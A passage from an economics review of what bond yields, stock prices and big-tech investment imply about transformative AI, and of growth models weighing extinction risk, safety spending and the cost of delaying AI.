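To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates, keeping the same number of dates in each year. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance would produce changes this extreme about 4 percent of the time within 15 days of a release and 13 percent of the time within 30 days. They also split the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier or later. The 17 releases that moved it earlier account for most of the decline, and their corrected figures are 0.7 percent for 15 days and 4 percent for 30 days. The other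 13 show no significant change.

The pattern has held up reasonably well. Andrews and Farboodi found falling yields in an earlier version that covered only 2023 and 2024, and the 2025 releases also suggest a fall. However, 16 of the 30 release dates are in 2025, and each has a window of 61 trading days. The year has only about 250 trading days, so a typical day falls within three or four windows. The method can separate the overlapping effects only if every release has a similar effect. Another weakness is that the S&P 500 and the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, showed no comparable pattern.

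Chow and colleagues' argument predicts that good news about AI raises yields, but yields fell. If one typical investor sets bond prices and γ is 2, the average decline could mean that each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. It could equally mean that each release lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, by 0.098 percentage points. The yield alone cannot show which of the two changed. The second number is twice the first because the interest-rate formula multiplies growth by γ.

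Andrews and Farboodi compare ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio did change at long maturities, so the probability of an extreme outcome cannot be the whole explanation. They also find the implied changes surprisingly large, since expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points if all 30 releases had the average effect.

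Good news about AI could lower yields for other reasons, even if investors expect faster growth. One is that the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose from AI. In a 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Another is that AI enriches people who save most of any extra income, which increases the supply of savings. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models this.

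Lustig, Kung and Paron offer a fiscal explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026). Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, which makes government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. The 10-year yield fell by 0.09 points over 15 days around the releases they consider, equivalent to only 0.013 points of extra growth. The price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear change around releases, which counts against this explanation. But safer public finances could also lower yields by reducing the inflation that bondholders expect.

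According to Andrews and Farboodi, Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of models that anyone can download. This would fit explanations based on who receives the gains, since closed models concentrate profits in fewer companies. The event study is fairly good evidence that bond investors react to AI news, but it does not show whether they expect AI to speed up or slow economic growth.

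### Saving for a share of AI labor

An earlier model by Maresca, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, adds an income loss to the interest-rate argument. In the model, transformative AI raises productivity growth from 1.8 percent a year to 30 percent, a figure from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson. AI also replaces all human labor, and the income from that labor goes to households according to how much capital they own when AI arrives.

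A parameter λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labor depends on the capital it owns. At λ = 0, every household gets an equal share of AI labor, so only growth changes. At λ = 1, a household with 10 percent more capital than average gets 10 percent more AI labor. It gets 21 percent more at λ = 2 and 46 percent more at λ = 4.

Maresca takes the arrival odds from two forum posts by Ajeya Cotra and from Metaculus. Maresca turns these forecasts into a smooth curve by assuming that AI needs an uncertain number of breakthroughs of uncertain difficulty, with one attempt each month. The model counts any probability of arrival beyond 60 years as probability that transformative AI never arrives. The table shows real interest rates in the model's first year.

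| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 percent | 3.1 percent | 7.2 percent | 5.7 percent |
| 1 | 9.9 percent | 16.3 percent | 12.2 percent | 12.5 percent |
| 2 | 10.5 percent | 17.7 percent | 12.9 percent | 14.1 percent |
| 4 | 10.9 percent | 18.5 percent | 13.3 percent | 15.4 percent |

Expected growth alone barely affects the one-year rate, because AI is unlikely to arrive within a year. Competition for AI labor adds 7 to 15 percentage points to that rate, depending on λ and the arrival odds. Most of that increase comes between λ = 0 and λ = 1, so interest rates in this model could show whether ownership matters but would give little information about how much it matters. At λ = 1, the 30-year rate is also nearly the same for both sets of arrival odds.

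Households in the model initially save about 80 percent of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Because they all save equally, nobody gains a larger share of AI labor, and everyone consumes less than they would if they could agree to save less.

So much saving would normally lower interest rates, and the return on capital does fall. The bond rate stays high because only capital counts toward a household's share of AI labor. Someone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up part of that share, and so demands a higher interest rate. If bonds counted equally, the bond rate in the model would equal the falling return on capital. The predicted rise in interest rates therefore depends on the assumption that bonds don't count, which is questionable because a household could sell its bonds and buy AI shares when arrival looked close.

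### AI stocks as insurance

In Chen's model, investors buy AI stocks as insurance against a singularity, a sudden leap in AI that cuts their consumption by 25 percent. The insurance is only partial because founders and early backers own much of the AI industry privately. In a singularity, total dividends rise by 50 percent and the AI companies' share of them rises from 15 to 32 percent.

If the yearly probability of a singularity is 0.1 percent and there is no risk of extinction, AI stocks cost 10.4 times their yearly dividend and other stocks cost 9.8 times theirs. At 1 percent, the ratios rise to 26.5 and 13.3, so AI stocks are about twice as expensive relative to their dividends. If a fifth of singularities cause extinction, the ratio for AI stocks falls to 20.5.

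The evidence that such a premium exists is suggestive at best. The NASDAQ index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster earnings growth explains part of that. The model also fails to match the level of prices. Wachter and Wachter report that the S&P 500 traded at about 94 times dividends in May 2026.

Chen's preface warns that one of the AI-written propositions, about when households would block AI development, is incorrect as stated. The equation for non-AI stocks does reproduce the paper's table, and it shows clearly why one price cannot reveal both the probability of an event and the size of the loss. Without extinction risk, the price of these stocks divided by their dividends is A/(1 − A), where

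A = 0.905 × [1 + p × (wG − 1)].

Here p is the yearly probability of a singularity, G is the factor by which the dividends grow when it happens, and 0.905 combines ordinary growth and discounting. The weight w, equal to 1/(1 − L)^γ, is the value of an extra dollar to investors who have lost a fraction L of their consumption, relative to its value without the loss. With Chen's γ of 4, w is 1.5 for a 10 percent loss, 3.2 for a 25 percent loss and 16 for a 50 percent loss.

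The price determines only the product p × (wG − 1). The same price for non-AI stocks, for which G is 1.2, is therefore consistent with very different beliefs:

| Loss of consumption | Yearly probability | Median wait | Price of non-AI stocks, relative to dividends | Price of AI stocks, relative to dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3.4 percent | 20 years | 13.3 | 37 |
| 25 percent | 1.0 percent | 69 years | 13.3 | 27 |
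| 50 percent | 0.15 percent | About 450 years | 13.3 | 23 |

An investor who expects a singularity within a few decades and one who expects it to take centuries could agree on the price of non-AI stocks if the second expects a larger loss. The probability multiplied by the loss is 0.34 percent a year in the first row and 0.08 percent in the last. The two figures can support the same price because risk-averse investors give large losses extra weight.

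The AI stock prices in the last column come from applying the same formula to the whole market, with a G of 1.5, and subtracting the value of the non-AI stocks. They differ from row to row, so we could use them to tell the rows apart if we knew how much AI dividends would grow, but nobody knows that. If the yearly probability is 2.9 percent, the loss is 10 percent and the AI companies' share of dividends rises to 27 percent instead of 32, both prices are the same as in the middle row. A yearly probability of 0.16 percent and a loss of 50 percent also give those prices if the share rises to 36 percent.

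Outside information about arrival can help estimate the loss, but any error in it carries over to the estimate. If the price of non-AI stocks is 13.3 times dividends, the formula implies a loss of about 12 percent when the median arrival date is 2050, but only about 2 percent when it is 2033.

Investors would also pay less for AI stocks as insurance if they expected the government to redistribute some of the gains from AI. Chen considers a singularity that multiplies total consumption by 10 but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of its old level, so the household's consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners' consumption would raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its old level, even if administration and waste took more than a quarter of the revenue. A small premium on AI stocks could therefore mean that investors consider a singularity unlikely, expect a small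 loss or trust the government to compensate them.

### Inferring a boom from investment

Wachter and Wachter start from investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. It totaled $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026 and an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027. If the companies expect at least to break even, their spending implies a minimum increase in the productivity of AI capital.

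The calculation assumes that a quarter of the capital wears out each year. Investment of $155 billion in 2022 would then have maintained a stock worth 155/0.25 = $620 billion. If productivity rises by a factor B, companies want B times as much capital, and they must also replace what wears out. Total investment over the four years from 2024 to 2027 is therefore

620 × (1.75B − 0.75).

Setting this equal to the total of $2,452 billion gives a B of about 2.7. The 2027 estimate is 44 percent of that total, and none of the companies had issued formal guidance for that year. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, B would be 2.4.

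The method measures what investors and managers believe, which could be wrong. Companies might also overinvest because each expects to win a market that cannot support them all. Wachter and Wachter address this by applying the formula to each company as if it were the only survivor. The implied boom ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so every company's spending still requires a large gain.

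The model assumes a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, a value chosen to represent maximum uncertainty.

| Further booms by 2030 | Probability | Added output by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 percent | 5 percent | 8 percent |
| One | 50 percent | 20 percent | 19 percent |
| Two | 25 percent | 58 percent | 39 percent |

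For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer the probability of a boom from the stock market. Dividends were about 1 percent of stock prices in May 2026. If investors require a real return of about 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. A boom raises productivity by 170 percent, so a yearly probability of 4 percent produces that expected growth (0.04 × 1.7 = 0.07).

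The identification problem here involves a gain instead of a loss. Stock prices determine only the expected gain of 7 percent, which could also come from a 7 percent chance that productivity doubles or a 1.75 percent chance that it quintuples. The investment data help by providing a separate estimate of the boom's size. But that estimate covers only the boom that has already started, and later ones may not be as large.

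The 7 percent is uncertain because it includes an assumed 5 percent premium for the risk of holding stocks. With a 3 percent premium, expected growth would be under 5 percent and the probability of a boom would be less than 3 percent. The calculation also attributes all dividend growth to AI booms, although ordinary growth must account for some of it.

This model offers another reason why interest rates might stay low. Once the AI sector dominates the economy, booms add almost 4 percentage points a year to expected consumption growth. With a risk aversion of 3, the safe interest rate rises only from 3.6 to 4.2 percent, because the timing of booms is so uncertain that people value safe assets highly. The extra return investors demand for holding stocks rises from 0.4 to 3.5 percent. With a risk aversion of 1, the safe rate would rise by about 2 percentage points. If investors expect growth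 to come in rare jumps, low rates are weaker evidence against transformative AI than in Chow and colleagues' original argument.

### High valuations that help cause growth

In Caballero's model, asset prices reflect beliefs about AI and also affect how much AI capital companies build. High stock prices make it cheaper for companies to raise money, so they build more. That capital does work that people used to do, which shifts income toward its owners. The owners save a larger part of their income as they get richer, and their savings eventually lower interest rates enough to support the larger capital stock.

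The economy can therefore settle at a low or a high level of capital, with a threshold between them. If it starts at the low level and investors value companies correctly, it stays there. But if investors overestimate the return on AI capital, they bid up stock prices, and companies invest more. If the capital stock passes the threshold before investors discover their mistake, the economy continues to the high level even though stock prices fall back. Otherwise, it returns to the low level.

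The outcome depends on how fast investors learn. In the model, an initial overestimate x₀ shrinks to x₀/(1 + ht) after t years, where h is the initial speed of learning. If investors start by expecting an extra return of 4 percentage points and h is 0.5, the overestimate falls to 2 points after two years and 1 point after six. Meanwhile, every unit of new capital reduces the optimism needed to sustain the expansion.

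Workers earn higher wages at the high level, although their share of income is lower. The capital owners who pay for the expansion consume less while it lasts and bear the losses when stock prices fall. Interest rates rise during the expansion, when companies compete for funds, and end up lower than they started. Rates therefore rise on bonds that mature during the expansion and fall on bonds that mature long after it.

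Caballero's numbers are illustrative, so we can't tell from the model whether today's economy has such a threshold or how close it might be. If the mechanism is real, high stock prices reflect investors' expectations that AI will arrive and also help bring it about. A later crash would show that investors had paid too much, but the data centers would remain, and the crash alone would not show that the technology had failed.

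## When the loss is permanent: catastrophe in growth models

Asset prices reveal little about the risk of human extinction, because no investor would be alive to collect on a bet that it happens. To weigh extinction against faster growth, economists instead calculate the largest extinction risk that a planner maximizing total welfare would accept. For the same AI and the same discount rate, published answers range from any risk short of certain extinction down to about one in 90,000, and the AI's arrival date explains almost none of that range.

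### What a year of life is worth

The planner has to compare being dead with being poorer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working paper behind the 2024 article, sets the utility of death to zero and adds a constant ū to the utility of the living:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

Jones chooses ū to match data on the value of life. American agencies spend up to about $10 million to prevent one death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per remaining year of life, or about six times the average American's annual consumption. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, ū must be 7. A year of life then provides 7 − 1 = 6 units of utility today, and even infinite consumption would raise that only to 7.

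In Jones's simpler model, people choose how long to run a dangerous AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and adds a 1 percent risk of extinction. People should continue as long as the extra growth is worth more than the expected loss of life, and stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption (10 percent divided by 1 percent).

If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, people should stop using AI once a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption. It is now worth 6. With logarithmic utility, it reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and involves a 33 percent risk of extinction. With a γ of 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and involves a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the stopping point falls to 5, which is below the current value, so people should never start using AI,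 even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up."

### A one-time gamble

Jones's richer model needs no yearly risk. People face the whole risk of extinction when they adopt AI, and if they survive, consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2. Welfare is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) N(t) u(c(t)) dt,

where N is the population. The planner accepts any risk up to 1 − W(no AI)/W(AI). Discounting, births and deaths together reduce the weight of future utility by 2 percent a year. With a γ of 2, the integral equals 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g), where g is the growth rate. That is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the largest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent.

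| Risk aversion (γ) | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent | 27 percent |

With a γ of 2 or 3, infinite consumption is barely better than 10 percent growth, because utility from consumption is already close to its ceiling. That ceiling doesn't limit the gains from living longer. If AI also cuts yearly mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, the planner accepts a risk of catastrophe of more than one in four. The acceptable risk here therefore depends more on the mortality assumption than on any assumption about growth.

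Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate until distant generations count almost fully, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at a γ of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. With the lower mortality, it rises from 30 to 91 percent. Part of that increase comes from population growth, because births continue at the old rate while fewer people die.

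The value of life in this model comes from decisions about small risks to individuals. For the planner, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is therefore exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that many people would consider the first much worse, a view that would justify lower limits.

### Four steps to catastrophe

Growiec and Prettner divide the path to catastrophe into four steps: transformative AI arrives (with probability p₁), it takes over the main decisions (p₂), its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), or its goals are good at first but it cannot correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The overall probability of catastrophe is

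p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the total probability of doom is 19 percent. Values of 100, 30, 30 and 50 percent give almost the same total, 20 percent. But the share of the risk that comes immediately after the takeover falls from two thirds to less than half, and the chance of a takeover that goes well rises from 6 to 11 percent. An expert's single probability of doom therefore isn't enough to calculate welfare, and no one has asked experts for the four separate numbers. Growiec and Prettner mostly avoid the problem by calculating how much risk the planner would tolerate instead of how much is likely.

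Their welfare integral starts at the takeover:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) M(t) u(C(t)) dt, with u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ).

M(t) is the probability that humanity is still alive after t years. C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, below which people die, so utility is zero both at subsistence and after death.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth without a takeover | 1.75 percent a year | Historical data |
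| Growth after a takeover | 5 to 40 percent a year | Grid, around the 20 to 30 percent growth of computing |
| Discount rate | 0.2 to 5 percent a year | Grid |
| Risk aversion | 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2 | Grid, guided by studies of individual behavior |
| Probabilities of the four steps | Varied | Guesses, or solved for |
| Consumption at the takeover, relative to subsistence | About 47,000, implied by the results | Today's consumption, with no stated unit |

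With a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth after the takeover, the planner accepts up to a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction if γ is 1, but only 0.28 percent if γ is 1.5. (One sentence in the paper gives the second figure as 0.0028 percent, but the table lists 0.0028 as a probability and the discussion uses 0.28 percent.) If γ is 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction, because utility grows faster than the discount rate and total discounted utility is therefore infinite.

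Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ above 1, which most studies of individuals support. They conclude that a planner with realistic preferences would almost always avoid transformative AI unless it were almost completely safe. They add that the few people who decide whether to deploy it may be much less cautious than the average person.

### The subsistence level

That conclusion depends heavily on the last row of the table. With a γ of 1.5, utility is 2 × (1 − 1/√C). If consumption starts at C₀ and grows at rate g, welfare without extinction is

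W = 2 × [1/ρ − k/(ρ + g/2)], where k = 1/√C₀.

At a 3 percent discount rate, this is 2 × (33.33 − 25.81k) with ordinary growth and 2 × (33.33 − 5.56k) with AI growth of 30 percent. The largest acceptable risk is therefore

p = 20.25k/(33.33 − 5.56k).

Setting p to 0.0028 gives a k of 0.0046 and a C₀ of about 47,000. The same C₀ reproduces the results for a γ of 1 and 2. Growiec and Prettner say they use today's consumption level but don't give the number. The 47,000 figure is close to what an average American consumes in dollars per year, which would put subsistence at about $1 a year.

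Nobody can live on that amount. If people instead consume 50 times the subsistence level, k is 0.141 and the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 percent to 8.8 percent. Subsistence would then be about $940 a year, or $2.60 a day, which is close to international poverty lines for the poorest countries.

The subsistence level matters because it sets the value of life. With this utility function and a γ of 1.5, a year of life is worth 2 × (√C₀ − 1) years of consumption. This comes to about 430 when C₀ is 47,000 and 12 when it is 50. C₀ has to be 16 to match the value of 6 that Jones takes from American data. The table applies the same calculation to other values of γ.

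| Risk aversion (γ) | Value of a year of life, C₀ = 47,000 | Acceptable risk | Value of a year of life, C₀ = 50 | Acceptable risk | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45 percent | 4 | 68 percent | 59 percent |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28 percent | 12 | 8.8 percent | 16 percent |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001 percent | 49 | 1.1 percent | 8 percent |

In the original results, raising risk aversion (γ) from 1 to 1.5 lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of about 160. Most of that drop occurs because the higher γ also raises the value of a year of life, from 11 to 430 years of consumption. If that value is fixed at 6 years of consumption for both values of γ, the acceptable risk falls by a factor of less than 4.

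There could be good reasons to value humanity's survival at more than six years of consumption per person per year, since the American figure comes from small risks to individuals. But a modeler who wants to use a value of 430 should argue for it openly rather than let it follow from the choice of units.

The growth rate of the AI economy has a modest effect compared with that choice. With a C₀ of 47,000 and a γ of 1.5, raising the growth rate from 5 to 40 percent a year increases the acceptable risk only from 0.11 to 0.30 percent. Even with infinite consumption, the acceptable risk would be no more than 0.36 percent.

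### Date of arrival and date of catastrophe

The arrival date matters even less. If the takeover happens 20 years later, people are about 42 percent richer when they face the gamble, so they have more to lose and less to gain. The acceptable risk falls from 0.28 to about 0.24 percent, or from 8.8 to 7.4 percent if C₀ is 50 today. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, the same delay lowers it from 4.9 to 3.2 percent. These figures compare taking the gamble at a given date with never taking it. Choosing how long to wait is a different problem, because the danger may change in the meantime.

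The date of the catastrophe matters more. At a 3 percent discount rate, losing everything after 50 years counts about 22 percent as much as losing it now. The planner therefore accepts a 1.2 percent chance that AI causes extinction 50 years after the takeover, compared with 0.28 percent for immediate extinction. With a C₀ of 50, the acceptable chance of extinction after 50 years is almost 40 percent.

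Growiec and Prettner also calculate how long after the takeover extinction would have to come for the planner to accept it, if extinction were certain. The minimum delay is 42 years for a γ of 1 and 196 years for a γ of 1.5. The 196-year figure is equivalent to the 0.28 percent, because at a 3 percent discount rate everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28 percent of welfare. With a C₀ of 50, the minimum delay falls from 196 to 82 years.

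Lower discount rates push the date later, to 613 years at 1 percent and more than 3,500 years at 0.2 percent. In the paper's table, they raise the acceptable risk of immediate extinction only when γ is 1 or lower, although the text states that a more patient population would accept more of this risk. With a γ of 1.5, cutting the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 percent lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent. It falls because a patient planner gives more weight to the distant future, when ordinary growth would have brought utility close to its ceiling anyway.

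Danger may also build up as the economy grows, for example through pollution or people's loss of control over their lives. In one version, the yearly hazard rises with consumption toward an upper limit. If γ is 1, the planner accepts a limit of at most about 1.7 percent a year, a hazard at which humanity could expect to survive for about 60 years. If γ is 1.5, the planner accepts at most about 0.009 percent.

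This version is meant to represent mounting risk, but with a C₀ of 47,000 the hazard starts at 90 percent of its limit. With a C₀ of 50, it would take about 23 years to reach that level at 30 percent growth. The subsistence level therefore also determines whether the hazard builds up over time or starts near its limit.

### How safe is the alternative?

All these calculations compare a world with AI to one in which extinction is impossible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to treating stagnation as perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, further development can reduce the total risk by producing safety technology sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

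Growiec and Prettner acknowledge other risks but argue that the risk from AI is several orders of magnitude larger. The other risks are better compared with the risk that the planner would accept, which is tiny in their main case. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with about 10 percentage points of that from AI. The other 7 points imply a hazard of about 0.09 percent a year. If well-behaved AI removed that hazard, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction would rise from 0.28 to about 3 percent, even with a C₀ of 47,000. Ord's numbers are judgments, and AI could just as well add to the other dangers, for example by helping someone design a pathogen.

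A constant background hazard has the same effect on welfare as a higher discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives discounting from individual mortality and the risk of extinction. A 3 percent discount rate may therefore already include some extinction risk. If so, a modeler who adds a separate hazard would count that risk twice.

### How much to spend on safety

If people are going to develop AI anyway, the practical question is how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, studies a person who divides income between consumption and safety for a period of T years and then faces a single risk of extinction. The person maximizes

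u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

where x is spending on safety, δ(x) is the remaining risk, β is the discount factor and V is the value of life after the period. Part of the risk is beyond anyone's control, and the rest shrinks exponentially as spending rises. The baseline counts only people alive today.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations | Best yearly spending when only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
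| Risk with no spending | 1 percent | 0 to 2 percent | 8.3 percent of GDP at 0.5 percent, 23.2 at 2 percent |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50 percent | 0 to 100 percent | 5.9 percent of GDP at 20 percent, 20.8 at 80 percent |
| Share of the removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | 50 percent | 0 to 99 percent | 7.2 percent of GDP at 20 percent, 12.5 at 80 percent |
| Value of remaining life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | 8.3 percent of GDP at $5 million, 20.2 at $15 million |
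| Years until the risk is over | 10 | 5 to 20 | 16.9 percent of GDP at 5 years, 10.2 at 20 years |

In the baseline, the optimal level of safety spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for 10 years. Jones also runs 10 million simulations that draw each value at random from its range, and the optimal level averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. These percentages reflect the chosen ranges, since nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes.

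In the baseline, the first dollar of spending saves about $4.20 worth of expected life. Spending would therefore not be worthwhile if the risk were below about a quarter of a percent or safety work were less than a quarter as effective. The upper end of the risk range is low compared with the medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. When Jones extends the range to 10 percent, average spending rises to 20.7 percent of GDP.

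With 20 years to prepare instead of 5, the share of GDP spent on safety each year falls from 16.9 to 10.2 percent, but total spending rises from about 0.8 to 2 years' worth of GDP. A longer period allows more safety work before the danger comes.

These large sums don't depend on concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general. If Jones also counts one future generation as large as the present one, optimal spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

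Growiec and Prettner report even higher figures. With logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This is the maximum value of complete safety, not a recommended budget, because their model doesn't include the effects of safety spending. The subsistence level matters less here. If a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption, the figure is still about 80 percent.

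### Losses short of extinction

Many outcomes fall between a boom and extinction, with people surviving but permanently worse off. Growiec and Prettner count permanent loss of human control as part of "doom" and give it the same value as extinction, zero. Zero could be far too low if people live comfortably under an AI's rule, or too high if they suffer.

Suppose a bad outcome leaves everyone alive but permanently reduces consumption to a fraction of what it would have been without AI. The table shows the highest probability of this outcome at which the planner would still accept AI, calculated from their formula with a γ of 1.5 and a 3 percent discount rate.

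| Bad outcome | Acceptable probability, 5 percent AI growth | Acceptable probability, 30 percent AI growth |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption 25 percent lower forever | 66 percent | 84 percent |
| Consumption 50 percent lower forever | 42 percent | 65 percent |
| Consumption 90 percent lower forever | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Immediate extinction, C₀ = 50 | 3.5 percent | 8.8 percent |
| Immediate extinction, C₀ = 47,000 | 0.11 percent | 0.28 percent |

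The subsistence level has no effect on the first three rows, because the gain and the loss are both in consumption. It matters only when the trade-off is between consumption and survival.

With a C₀ of 47,000, halving everyone's consumption reduces utility by 0.2 percent, so the planner considers it no worse than a 0.2 percent risk of extinction. American agencies would value a 0.2 percent risk of death at about $20,000 per person. Someone who consumes $47,000 a year would lose more than that in the first year after the cut. With a C₀ of 50, halving consumption reduces utility by 7 percent.

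Averages also hide losses that fall on only some people. A planner who looks only at total consumption would count Chen's tenfold boom as a large gain, even though it halves the typical household's consumption. Growiec and Prettner describe a welfare function that penalizes inequality but leave the penalty out of their calculations.

Past economic disasters could help modelers choose realistic partial losses. In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) used consumption data for 24 countries to identify every fall of at least 10 percent from peak to trough. They found 95, so a country had about a 3.5 percent chance of entering one in any year. The average fall was 22 percent and lasted three and a half years. Some falls were much deeper, such as those of 64 percent in Japan and 68 percent in Taiwan by 1945. The United States had only two, of 16 percent in 1921 and 21 percent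 in 1933, so American data alone would be misleading.

The worst crises are the most likely to leave gaps in the data. Malaysia and Singapore, for example, have no consumption figures for most of the Second World War. Barro and Ursúa exclude countries with such gaps, because using only their peaceful years would make disasters look rarer than they were. But excluding them also removes some severe crises from the sample.

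Most countries recovered at least partly. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2013) estimated that roughly half of the fall in consumption is later reversed. An earlier version put the average fall at about 30 percent, reached after six years, which implies a lasting loss of around 15 percent. In the calculation above, the planner would accept a 90 percent chance of such a loss for a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth. Subtracting these disasters from the no-AI path would count them twice, since the historical growth rate already includes them.

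The disaster data also provide evidence on risk aversion. Barro and Ursúa need a γ of 3.5 to explain why stocks have earned about 7 percentage points a year more than short-term government debt. If γ is 3.5 and a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 2.3 percent at 30 percent AI growth. However, their γ measures only people's dislike of risk, while γ in the extinction models also measures their dislike of uneven consumption over time. Their estimate also treats the losses as permanent. Recoveries make stocks less risky, so a model that includes them would need a higher γ to explain the same returns.

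The historical record is most useful for wars, financial collapses and other survivable crises that AI might cause. It is a weaker guide to a worldwide loss of control, because countries like Japan rebuilt with help and trade from abroad, and people still ran their own governments. It contains no information on the probability of human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

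## What a deliberate delay costs and what it buys

People could delay launching a dangerous AI instead of launching it now or never. Delay would postpone AI's benefits but give researchers time to make it safer. The loss from waiting depends on how much AI would raise output and lengthen lives. The gain depends mostly on how much safer a month of research would make AI, and there is very little evidence for that number.

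### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose AI raises annual output once, from 100 to 120. A one-year delay loses 20 in output, which is one year of the gain, and then the economy catches up. The total loss is the same if firms adopt AI gradually, because the delay moves the whole adoption curve back by a year.

If AI permanently raises growth, an economy that delays it never catches up with the path it would have followed without the delay. A delay of D years multiplies all later output by e^(−(g₁ − g₀)D), where g₀ and g₁ are the growth rates without and with AI. A one-year delay leaves output about 3 percent lower if AI raises growth from 2 to 5 percent, and about 12 percent lower if AI raises it from 2 to 15 percent. A five-year delay lowers output by about 14 percent in the first case and 48 percent in the second. The loss looks smaller when measured in time, because an economy that is 12 percent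 behind and growing at 15 percent a year reaches each level of output only about 10 months late.

The effect of a given percentage loss on welfare depends on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, losing 12 percent of consumption always lowers utility by 0.13 units a year, however rich people are. With a risk aversion (γ) of 2, the same loss lowers utility by 0.14 units at today's consumption but by only 0.014 once people consume ten times as much. Utility is then close to its upper limit, so a permanent gap in output soon has little effect on welfare.

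The table shows what a one-year delay costs at a 3 percent discount rate if a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the value Jones uses. The last two columns show how much the delay must reduce a small, one-time risk of extinction to be worthwhile.

| Growth with AI | Cost in years of today's consumption, γ = 1 | Cost, γ = 2 | Risk reduction needed, γ = 1 | Risk reduction needed, γ = 2 |
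|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 15 percent | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

When γ is 2, utility is bounded, so even infinite consumption would raise the loss from a year's delay to only about one year of consumption. A planner with this utility function would therefore accept a year's delay in exchange for a risk reduction of less than half a percentage point.

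These figures assume that a delay stops all of AI's benefits, but a pause in training new models would not. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, points out that users could still fine-tune existing models, build better software around them and reorganize their companies, and reports finding no great analysis of how much growth would remain. If adoption lags capability by a decade, much of the near-term gain would come from existing models, so a short pause would cost less than the table's figures imply.

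### Waiting while people die

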